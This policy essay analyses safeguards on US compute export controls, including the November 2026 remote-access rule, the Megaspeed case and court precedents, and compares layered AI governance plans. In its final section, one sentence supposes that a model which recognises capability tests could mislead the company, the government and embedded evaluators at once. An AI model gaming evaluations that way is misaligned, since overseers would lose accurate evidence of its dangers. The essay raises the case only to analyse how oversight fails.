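Sastry and colleagues recommend two kinds of safeguard, both written into statute where possible. Substantive safeguards limit what the government may do, for example which controls it can impose, what information it can demand and which companies it can regulate. Procedural safeguards limit how it uses those powers. Examples include public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protection, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator, court review, advisory boards and public reports.

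Suppose a law forbids the regulator from collecting the names of customers who rent fewer than 1,000 chips. That protects small customers even from a hostile official who follows every procedure. If the law instead lets the regulator ask about any customer once a judge approves, the regulator can respond to a danger that lawmakers didn't foresee, but customers are protected only if the judge rejects unjustified requests.

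The other guardrails that Sastry and colleagues propose mostly narrow the scope of control:

- **Leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone.** They estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022, so a law limited to them would leave nearly every computer untouched.
- **Collect as little as possible.** Future hardware might tell a regulator only whether a job complied with the rules, a single yes or no.
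- **Control compute in advance only when the possible harm is so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards.** Fines and lawsuits can deal with smaller harms.
- **Review the thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.** By comparison, US law requires a review of the list of dangerous germs and toxins every two years.

Most of the listed procedural safeguards are routine in US domestic regulation, but export controls, the strongest US controls on compute, lack several of them.

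### The life of an American export control

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the normal procedure for federal rules. An agency publishes a proposal, reads the public's comments and explains its final choice, and a court can strike down an arbitrary rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from both this procedure and this kind of court review.

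| Stage | Ordinary federal rule | Export control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | The agency writes the rule, and the White House reviews important ones | Much the same, with the State, Defense and Energy departments usually taking part |
| Public comment | Before the rule is final | Not required, though BIS often invites comments afterwards |
| Start | Usually at least 30 days after publication | Can be immediate |
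| Court review | Judges can strike down an arbitrary rule | Mostly limited to constitutional claims and clear excesses of power |
| Congress | Can repeal the rule by a resolution, which the president can veto | The same |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually issues its chip controls as interim final rules, which have full legal force while the agency takes comments. It did so in October 2022 and again a year later with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The second rule responded to comments on the first, so the agency did read them, but this rule was also interim. BIS later revised and clarified the 2023 rules with another interim rule. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, three days before the comment period opened. When the period closed in March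 2025, the official record showed 13 comments. Companies may well have decided that lobbying in private was more useful than publicly criticising a rule already in force.

Instead of publishing a rule, BIS can send a company a letter saying that certain sales now need a licence. It used such a letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, and the public found out when Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

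A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, which normally passes the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments. They have 30 days to give their views. If they disagree, the case can go up to a committee of senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, not counting pauses for missing information, but it can take far longer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and an official described the backlog as the longest in over 30 years.

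If BIS intends to refuse a license, it has to tell the applicant why, and the applicant has 20 days to reply. After a refusal, the applicant has 45 days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS and can't challenge the rule itself.

Companies have much better protection against fines than against licence refusals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a fine only after giving the company notice and the chance of a formal hearing. It can refuse a licence without offering such a hearing, even though a refusal can cost the company more than any fine.

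The 2018 Act keeps licence applications confidential, so competitors and journalists can't see who received which licences. But the chair and the most senior minority-party member of a responsible congressional committee can each request the records. This may be the best safeguard in the Act because it works even if the president's party doesn't want to investigate, though someone in Congress has to know what to ask for.

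### How the government made the November 2026 rule

The remote access rule of November 2026 shows how few steps the law requires. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. But BIS issued the rule, is collecting the comments and will decide on licences.

This makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible. The people who read the comments didn't choose the 12 million TPP threshold. The National Security Council is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so outsiders may never see how its staff chose the figure.

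The rule took effect on publication, before the public could comment. The only grace periods Morrison Foerster mentions are 90 days for data centres already serving the affected customers and 30 days for certain shipments already in transit.

A data centre must have its licence, not just a pending application, within 90 days of the rule's publication. BIS's own timetable allows 90 days for a decision, so an operator would have had to apply on the first day to be sure of an answer in time. An operator that spent two weeks checking who owned its customers could miss the deadline even if it did everything right. BIS could easily fix this by letting a data centre continue its existing services while its application is pending.

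Under the rule, BIS reviews applications from these data centres case by case. This gives applicants a better chance than a presumption of denial, but it makes unequal treatment hard to detect. If BIS approves one Malaysian data centre and refuses another, neither can compare its file with the other's. If BIS published its criteria, such as the quality of customer checks or the right to inspect the site, a refused applicant could argue that it had met them.

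The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that now need licences because of diversion risk. The secretary must consult either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but doesn't need their consent. Marco Rubio currently holds both posts. The stated reason for covering a country is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which leaves a lot of room for judgement. A government in trade talks with Washington could reasonably wonder whether the decision might also depend on those talks.

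BIS's contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are hard to reconcile with its long-standing advice that its rules did not cover cloud computing. A company that relied on this advice has a strong argument against a penalty for past conduct, because American courts generally require the government to give fair notice of what it forbids.

The main threat to operators of existing data centres is losing access to new chips, rather than being fined. BIS could refuse an operator's next order without proving that the operator had broken any law, and even an operator with a good defence would have no hearing in which to present it.

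### When officials help a company by doing nothing

Safeguards against overreach don't help when officials protect a company by not acting. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule.

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, became a test case for this problem. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

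Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel approached the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges against Megaspeed are public, and nobody has proved that Nvidia's approach changed the investigation.

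Agencies also disagreed about whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments all wanted restrictions, but that "Commerce has the pen" and only it could impose them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Under the written procedure, however, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on listings. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Commerce still chairs the committee and publishes the list.

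Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, found that Commerce had not added any companies to the list in over a year. Their unnamed sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted action for fear of escalating the trade war with China. The department denied that the confrontation in the headline took place. The Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that President Trump later suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

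A president may legitimately put a trade truce ahead of one blacklisting. But the public can't tell such a decision from a favour to Nvidia, because the committee doesn't have to explain why it left a company off the list. It would help if Commerce had to act within 30 days of a majority of the departments asking for a listing, either by publishing it or by sending Congress a written explanation, in secret if necessary.

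Congressional Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026), and Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. Republicans have mixed motives, since they also want credit for tougher controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the Select Committee on the CCP, praised the November rule on the day BIS released it, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

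### How the EU changes its threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, but it must consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. After the Commission adopts the change, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either blocks the change. A new threshold would therefore take at least four months from the first public draft, and perhaps seven or more.

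The Commission's power to make such changes runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object. Either can revoke it at any time.

Individual companies have rights too. A developer whose model the Commission designates as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

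A company facing the Commission therefore gets a hearing before a decision and can go to an independent court afterwards, while an operator whose licence BIS refuses doesn't automatically get either. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a buyer who hears of a coming export ban can gain a great deal by ordering chips early. A developer gains little from rushing to train a model before the EU threshold changes, since crossing it triggers testing and paperwork. It would be fairer to compare the EU's procedure with the training thresholds in California and New York, which only a new law can change.

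The European system also protects companies better than it protects anyone else. A researcher who thinks the Commission let the provider of a dangerous model avoid its duties usually can't take the case to the EU's courts, because people who challenge a decision addressed to someone else must show that it affects them directly and individually.

### What the courts have decided

No American court appears to have ruled on the validity of the chip controls that began in 2022. The companies best placed to sue also want licences, as with the charge on chips for China. The closest cases concern other goods and other powers.

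**Statutory authority.** In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 Act didn't allow listings for human rights reasons. Because the Act rules out ordinary judicial review, Esquel had to show that the department had clearly exceeded its powers. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the company was unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court made such claims look even less promising in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), where it compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

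The phone maker Xiaomi did better because it challenged a different list, created under a law that allows ordinary court review. In 2021 the Defense Department labelled it a Chinese military company. The department's evidence included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A judge found this inadequate and blocked the designation, and the department soon dropped it. Court review forced the government to show its evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a win. The Chinese companies Hesai and DJI lost similar cases in 2025.

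An opponent of the November rule could argue that the 2018 Act covers exports of goods, software and technology, and that renting out a chip exports none of them. The House's vote in January 2026 to give Commerce explicit power over remote access suggests that many lawmakers saw a gap in the existing law. The government can reply that the rule controls the movement and use of the chips themselves, and that export rules have long treated a change in a product's use abroad as a transfer that can need a licence. The government's argument looks stronger for new shipments than for chips already in a data centre, where only the user changes.

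Other compute controls have a weaker legal basis. The customer identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions in an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this Act doesn't authorise tariffs. The ruling doesn't settle whether the Act authorises the checks, but it shows that the court will not accept every use of it. The Biden administration based its reporting duties for large training runs on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, and President Trump revoked them before any court ruled on their legality.

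The best precedent for a free speech challenge comes from the 1990s, when the United States required licences to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment when applied to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's decision, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

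A developer could cite these cases to challenge a ban on publishing model weights. The government would answer that weights are billions of numbers, which nobody reads to learn what their author thinks. The developer's argument would be even weaker against a limit on chips, because chips are goods, but a rule that cut off only developers of politically unwelcome models would be very hard to defend in court. Courts also give national security a lot of weight. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, even though 170 million Americans used it.

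Reporting duties raise a different problem, because forcing companies to speak can conflict with free speech protections. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they treated hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report the number of FLOP in a training run looks much safer because it requires a fact rather than an opinion. Duties to describe catastrophic risks are more open to legal challenge.

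American law gives customers little privacy in the records that businesses hold about them. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement to report large bank transactions, a ruling that would support similar reports on large compute customers. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the inspection first. A compute provider could make the same argument against a regulator that demanded its customer list without such a review.

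Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the state to restrict private use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is a substantive safeguard of the kind that Sastry and colleagues describe, but it doesn't bind the federal government.

### Speed and secrecy against accountability

The case for acting without notice is that buyers would otherwise stockpile. China bought unusually large numbers of Dutch lithography machines in the second half of 2023, before new Dutch licensing rules took full effect. Notice also gives opponents time to organise. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days to comply, and the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal two days before that deadline. Whether this was a failure of the procedure depends on one's view of the rule.

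But the stockpiling argument is weak for the November rule. By late August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported that a small group in the administration was preparing the rule. Buyers therefore had almost three months to try to rush an order, in a market where large orders took about a year. The government had lost the main benefit of secrecy while keeping most of its disadvantages.

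Governments can act quickly in an emergency and still have their rules scrutinized later. BIS could keep the power to issue interim rules immediately, but each would expire after a year unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version. This would have pressured BIS to finalize its October 2022 rule instead of issuing more interim rules.

Sunset clauses on compute controls can fail in two ways. Companies may wait for a rule to expire instead of complying with it. Presidents may also use other powers to keep expired rules in force. When the previous export control law lapsed in 2001, they kept its rules in place for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Congress could reduce the second risk by stating in the law that emergency powers can't extend an expired compute control.

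**Inspectors general** can read confidential licence files without publishing them, so they are well suited to checking whether BIS treats similar applicants alike. Their independence is now less secure. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without doing so, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. An inspector general who can be dismissed without notice may hesitate to investigate a cabinet secretary.

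**Whistleblowers** matter most when the official who should act is the one under suspicion. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. The Commerce and Justice departments point to 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the present administration. Both accounts could be true, since a department can pursue smugglers while sparing a well-connected company. Federal law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but they can't simply give confidential licence files to a newspaper. For several months of 2025, the board that hears their retaliation complaints had too few members to decide cases. A direct route to the congressional committees would be more dependable.

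**Public reporting** is the cheapest of these remedies and the hardest for a hostile president to undermine, because anyone can notice when a report is missing. A law from August 2025 requires Commerce to tell Congress each year about licence applications for exports to certain blacklisted companies. The law probably leaves out most licences under the November rule, because the data centres and many of their Chinese customers aren't on a blacklist. Every three months, BIS could publish how many applications for those licences it received from each country, how much TPP they covered, how many it approved and how long it took. If American-owned data centres waited 40 days and local rivals waited 200, BIS would have to explain the gap, though the gap wouldn't prove favouritism. These totals would reveal little to smugglers or competitors as long as BIS combined the figures for countries with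 only one or two applicants.

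## How layered proposals combine these instruments

Each instrument leaves gaps that another might fill. A tax doesn't stop a dangerous training run if the developer can afford it, and a ban on such runs doesn't work unless somebody measures them. Several writers have therefore designed plans that combine instruments in layers. Some plans control compute itself, while others control the companies that develop or use AI.

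### Plans that control compute

Sastry and colleagues start from three things a government needs to be able to do. Visibility means knowing who is building which AI systems. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. Enforcement means making developers follow the rules. They give four examples of each:

- **Visibility:** estimates based on public information about chips, compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers, an international chip registry, and monitoring of workloads that protects customers' privacy.
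- **Allocation:** extra compute for beneficial projects, redistribution within and between countries, changes to the overall pace of AI progress, and a joint international AI project.
- **Enforcement:** physical limits on the connections between chips, remote controls in the hardware, a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run, and digital enforcement of agreed norms.

The paper offers a list of options to choose from, and its 19 authors disagreed significantly about which would be desirable. But the later options depend on the earlier ones. A government can't enforce a limit on training, or move compute towards medical research, without knowing who has the compute now.

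*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a certain amount of compute anywhere in the world. It lists ten mechanisms in three groups. The technical group includes caps on a chip's FLOP, licences that work offline, chips that connect only to a fixed set of other chips, and locks on the models a chip can run. The traceability group includes tracking of key materials, a global registry, customer checks and a record of who has held each chip. The regulatory group consists of export and production controls.

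Al Ramiah and colleagues want every mechanism to meet three requirements (governance, enforcement and verification), which they explain by comparing them to a tax system. Governance sets the rules, as a tax code defines taxable income. Enforcement prevents or punishes violations, as when employers withhold tax from wages. Verification checks compliance afterwards, as a tax audit does. For a training limit of 10^25 FLOP, a treaty could set the limit, cloud companies could refuse unlicensed runs, and inspectors could later review the companies' logs.

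Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger for a pause, because a test can't reveal dangers that its designers never thought of. But they would use broad capability tests to update the compute limit. If a new model matched the previous best scores with half the compute, for example, a panel of experts might halve the limit. That would keep the limit relevant, but each improvement in efficiency would also shrink the training runs allowed for everyone else. They don't assume that the technology or political support for their plan exists yet.

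The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, surrounds two absolute caps on compute with other measures:

1. Developers report the compute behind every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. They can start with quarterly estimates, but would eventually have to attach cryptographic proof to each output.
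2. No more than 10^27 FLOP in total may go into any model's output, and no model may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both caps.
3. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous face strict liability, so they pay for harm even if nobody proves that they were careless. A victim can claim from any of the companies responsible. Safer systems qualify for a "safe harbour" with ordinary liability.
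4. Developers need licences that get more demanding as capability rises. The lowest tier requires only notification, while the highest requires numerical safety guarantees before development starts.

The first cap mainly limits training. Aguirre set it in March 2025, above the level of any model that existed then. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take almost ten months to reach it and cost about $1.9 billion to rent. Google's chips at the start of 2026 could have reached it in about eight days.

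The speed cap equals the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. A model that uses 1 trillion weights per token needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce each token, so the cap would allow it to produce 50 million tokens a second. The cap would restrict very large groups of AI agents, rather than any single conversation, because Aguirre treats connected networks and software as one system. A company could try to avoid the cap by running several groups that exchange results only occasionally, so the legal definition of "connected" would matter as much as the cap's numerical value.

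Aguirre acknowledges that the caps could quickly go out of date. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a training cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in three years to hold capabilities steady.

### Plans that govern developers

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would make companies buy regulation from private firms. (Gillian Hadfield is also one of Sastry's co-authors, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic.) For example, a government could set a low limit on the rate at which banks using AI approve fraudulent transactions, license private regulators that show they can keep banks within it, and require each bank to hire one. The regulator might write rules for the bank or build software that samples its transactions. Regulators would compete for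 the banks' business, and the government would audit them.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while letting industry bodies write them removes value judgements from democratic control. They propose that elected governments choose the goals and specialists choose the methods.

That division works well when failures are common enough to measure. For catastrophes, the government would learn very little from a private regulator's record. Suppose an accident happens once a century on average under a careful regulator and once every 20 years under a careless one. The careless regulator has a 77% chance of getting through five years without an accident, compared with 95% for the careful one. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

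Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* for building institutions before settling every rule. One such institution is a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, compute, training data, safety tests and known risks, but wouldn't have to pass any test.

Hadfield's main innovation is to require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. A foreign developer would then need to register to reach customers, and the government could quickly halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Buyers' software might have to check the register each time it sends the model a request. Hadfield would also register autonomous AI agents.

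Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, rely on insurers, auditors, buyers and investors. When premiums rose for commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners installed new roofs to get better rates. Insurance could similarly reward safer AI. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe the decision to invest in an AI system with a formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation of the return

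The standard deviation measures how uncertain the return is, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital chain expects a scheduling system to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $6 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is worth $7 million to the chain. If an audit and better safeguards cut the standard deviation to $2 million, the value rises to $9 million, so the chain would pay up to $2 million for them.

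But neither value changes if the system also causes $5 million of harm to people who can't make the chain pay. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that expected returns leave out such harm unless someone adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Insurers can't price risks that developers hide, so the plan needs standard disclosures.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, if the developers choose to meet a higher standard of care. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify that developers meet this standard. Several such bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard.

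Ball has three main objections to thresholds based on a model's compute or similar features. The frontier moves so fast that a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies that may be unable to comply. Many thresholds also did not cover the first reasoning models. And developers now update models almost weekly, so it is increasingly unclear what counts as "the model". Ball would instead regulate the company, including all its models and its internal practices.

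The first two objections remain convincing, but a law that covers frontier companies still needs a way to identify them, such as the compute-spending test discussed earlier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the most recent plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants US legislation to slow it down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five parts:

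1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
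5. The law also moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Outsiders could also simulate cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their models' weights, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

The speed limit could be a 60- to 90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave each model only about three months to work on the next.

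Amodei's plan governs developers at home and uses compute controls mainly against China, by limiting chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres. But the government could also use compute controls to set the pace of domestic AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference. This rule would be harder to check than to state, because reinforcement learning has a model generate huge numbers of practice answers, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would need to confirm that customers received the output.

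Ball and Amodei disagree most sharply about lawsuits. Ball would reward certified companies with legal protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that following the regulations should not protect a company from liability. Amodei's position keeps courts as a useful second check when a certifier makes a mistake. But it gives companies much less reason to seek certification voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia professor, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation.

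### The plans side by side

In the table, "developers" marks plans that govern companies rather than compute itself.

| Plan | What it governs | Incentive | Rule | Procedure | Who decides | What must exist first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sastry and colleagues | Compute | More compute for beneficial projects | Possible limits on clusters and risky runs | Reports, registry, monitoring | Governments, companies or international bodies | Reliable records; new hardware for some options |
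| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Compute | Fines for violations | No training above a threshold; production and export limits | Licences, customer checks, audits | Governments, with expert advice | International agreement, registry and new hardware |
| Aguirre | Compute, plus developers | Lower liability for safer systems | Caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Reports, safety cases, licences | Regulators and courts | Accounting standard, regulator and a US–China agreement |
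| Hadfield and Clark | Developers and users | Competition between private regulators | Outcomes set by government | Licensing and audits of private regulators | Government sets goals; private regulators choose methods | Measurable outcomes and enough private regulators |
| Hadfield | Developers and buyers | Access to customers | No commercial use of unregistered frontier models | Confidential disclosure and buyer checks | A national registry | A register that buyers can check quickly |
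| Moreira Tomei and colleagues | Developers and users | Cheaper insurance, easier sales and investment | Mostly private contract terms | Disclosure, audits, due diligence | Insurers, auditors, buyers and investors | Disclosure standards and data on losses |
| Ball | Developers | Protection from some lawsuits | A standard of care for companies that join | Private certification | Private bodies under government oversight | A statute and several certifiers |
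| Amodei | Developers; compute through export controls | Existing liability | Power to block models; waiting period | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators | Federal government, with licensed testers | A federal law, skilled testers and agreed measures |

### A dangerous model from a small training run

Suppose a start-up uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that specialises in breaking into computer networks. It then lets the model make thousands of attempts on each target.

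The compute plans mostly fail to cover this model, a limit that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Under the pause plan, experts could lower the threshold after discovering the problem, but a threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover a great many harmless ones.

Aguirre's reporting duty and both caps would miss it too. The start-up might even qualify for the safe harbour from strict liability, because its model is small and narrow. The licence tiers have the best chance of catching it, since Aguirre suggests that an especially risky specialised system, such as an expert in virology, should face more scrutiny.

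If a frontier company had trained the same model, Ball's certifier or Amodei's embedded evaluators could examine it despite its size, but they would probably never visit the start-up. Hadfield's registry would also miss the start-up's model unless the government added a test other than size. An insurer might ask about the model's hacking abilities, but a start-up that planned to commit crimes wouldn't apply for a policy. Plans that govern developers therefore do better at covering small models from large companies, but do little about those from small companies.

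### Compute rented through a foreign subsidiary

Suppose a large developer opens a subsidiary in a country without AI rules. The subsidiary rents 400,000 H100s there and trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP in about five months.

The data centre would be easy to find, since its chips alone would draw 280 megawatts. Finding out who was using it would require the provider's help. An ownership check could reveal the parent company, but only if the host country required it or the provider agreed to it. A chip registry would help the pause plan's inspectors in the same way. If the host country refused to cooperate, the other countries could stop selling it new chips, but they couldn't easily disable the ones already there.

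Aguirre's run limit would apply only if the host country adopted it. He expects hardware controls to help, for instance by withholding the digital permission a chip needs to keep running. The controls must be built into the chip before the subsidiary rents it.

Hadfield's buyer checks take effect later, when the parent tries to sell the finished model at home. The parent would have to register the model or lose its domestic business customers. But the subsidiary could sell the model elsewhere or use it internally, and Hadfield leaves open whether a company's internal use should require a registration check. Buyer checks therefore control sales much better than they control training.

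Hadfield and Clark would let governments recognise private regulators licensed abroad, so one regulator could supervise both a parent company and its subsidiary. A government should choose carefully which regulators it recognises, because another country could attract developers by licensing lenient ones. Ball's certifier could ask about every subsidiary, as could an insurer or investor during due diligence, but a developer that disliked the certifier's questions could give up its legal protection.

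Amodei's proposed law could reach the foreign subsidiary of an American company if Congress wrote it to cover the whole corporate group. For a Chinese parent company, the plan relies on export controls and limits on remote access. A parent in a third country might escape both.

### A government that abuses its power

In the third case, a minister wants to punish a laboratory that has criticised the government.

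Under a compute plan, a minister could delay a company's licence or cut off its chips. The safeguards that Sastry and colleagues recommend would help if courts and legislators enforced them. Aguirre accepts that his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computing power, but argues that it is safer than a merger between governments and AI companies and that it would limit oversight to hardware readings, without access to models or data.

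In a footnote, Aguirre suggests that a chip might need signed permission from a minimum number of separate authorities, which could divide the power. If any three of five could grant permission, one hostile government couldn't stop the laboratory, and one lenient government couldn't approve a dangerous run by itself. If all five had to agree, each would have a veto. The three-of-five rule offers no protection if three of the authorities answer to the same minister.

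Governments can also abuse their power by exempting themselves from the rules. A pause that inspectors enforced against companies but not military laboratories would concentrate control of AI in the state. International inspections could reduce that danger, though governments rarely welcome foreign inspectors at military sites.

Officials would be tempted to misuse Hadfield's "off-switch", the power to suspend a developer's registration, because the developer could lose its domestic business customers almost at once. Since disclosures are confidential, outsiders would also struggle to tell a genuine safety decision from retaliation. The law should require a prompt hearing after any suspension.

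Private regulators give a laboratory some protection, because under Hadfield and Clark's plan or Ball's it could move to another regulator unless the government threatened all their licences. Ball's plan gives the minister the least direct power, because a laboratory without a certificate can still operate. The market plan creates no new licensing power, but the government is a large customer and can punish a company by cancelling contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed.

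Stanton reports that Amodei would give the government power to block models, but only through "a well-defined administrative process". The condition is sensible, but the protection it offers would depend on details such as deadlines, published reasons and access to a court.

### When layers back each other up

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of violations. If their failures are independent, the second check catches 80% of what the first one misses, so only 4% of violations escape both (0.2 × 0.2). If both checks fail in exactly the same cases, 20% escape and the second check adds nothing. For checks with the same miss rate, the general formula is:

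share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of violations that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, 12% of violations escape both checks. A much worse second check can be more useful if its failures are independent of the first's. One that misses half of all violations would let only 10% escape (0.2 × 0.5). Two checks that each miss 20% would let 4% escape if they failed independently, and could let even fewer escape if each were designed to catch what the other misses.

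When safeguards fail together, it is often because they rely on the same measurement. A developer's report, a cloud company's bill and a chip's own counter are fairly independent ways to catch a lie about compute, because different parties produce them. But all three measure compute, so if a small model is dangerous, they can all correctly show that it is below the threshold without revealing the danger.

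Plans that don't rely on compute have the same problem. In the market plan, an insurer, auditor, buyer and investor might all read the same disclosure and miss a secret project that the developer left out. Amodei's embedded evaluators add better evidence because they can talk to staff and look for unreported projects. But if they judge danger with the same capability tests as the company and the government, a model that recognises those tests could mislead all three.

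Layered controls can also fail together if they depend on the same supplier. Location checks, usage records and digital licences could all rely on secret keys inside Nvidia's chips, so a thief who obtained the keys might defeat all three. Moreira Tomei and colleagues identify a similar problem for insurers when many businesses use the same underlying model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will hardly ever face more than 20 claims, or $20 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million in both cases, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

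Several layers can fail at once if they depend on the same agency. If one department issues chip licences, keeps the blacklist and inspects data centres, a minister who holds that department back weakens all three. State laws can be a backup. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's proposal that federal AI law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A state attorney general could then act even if a federal agency didn't.

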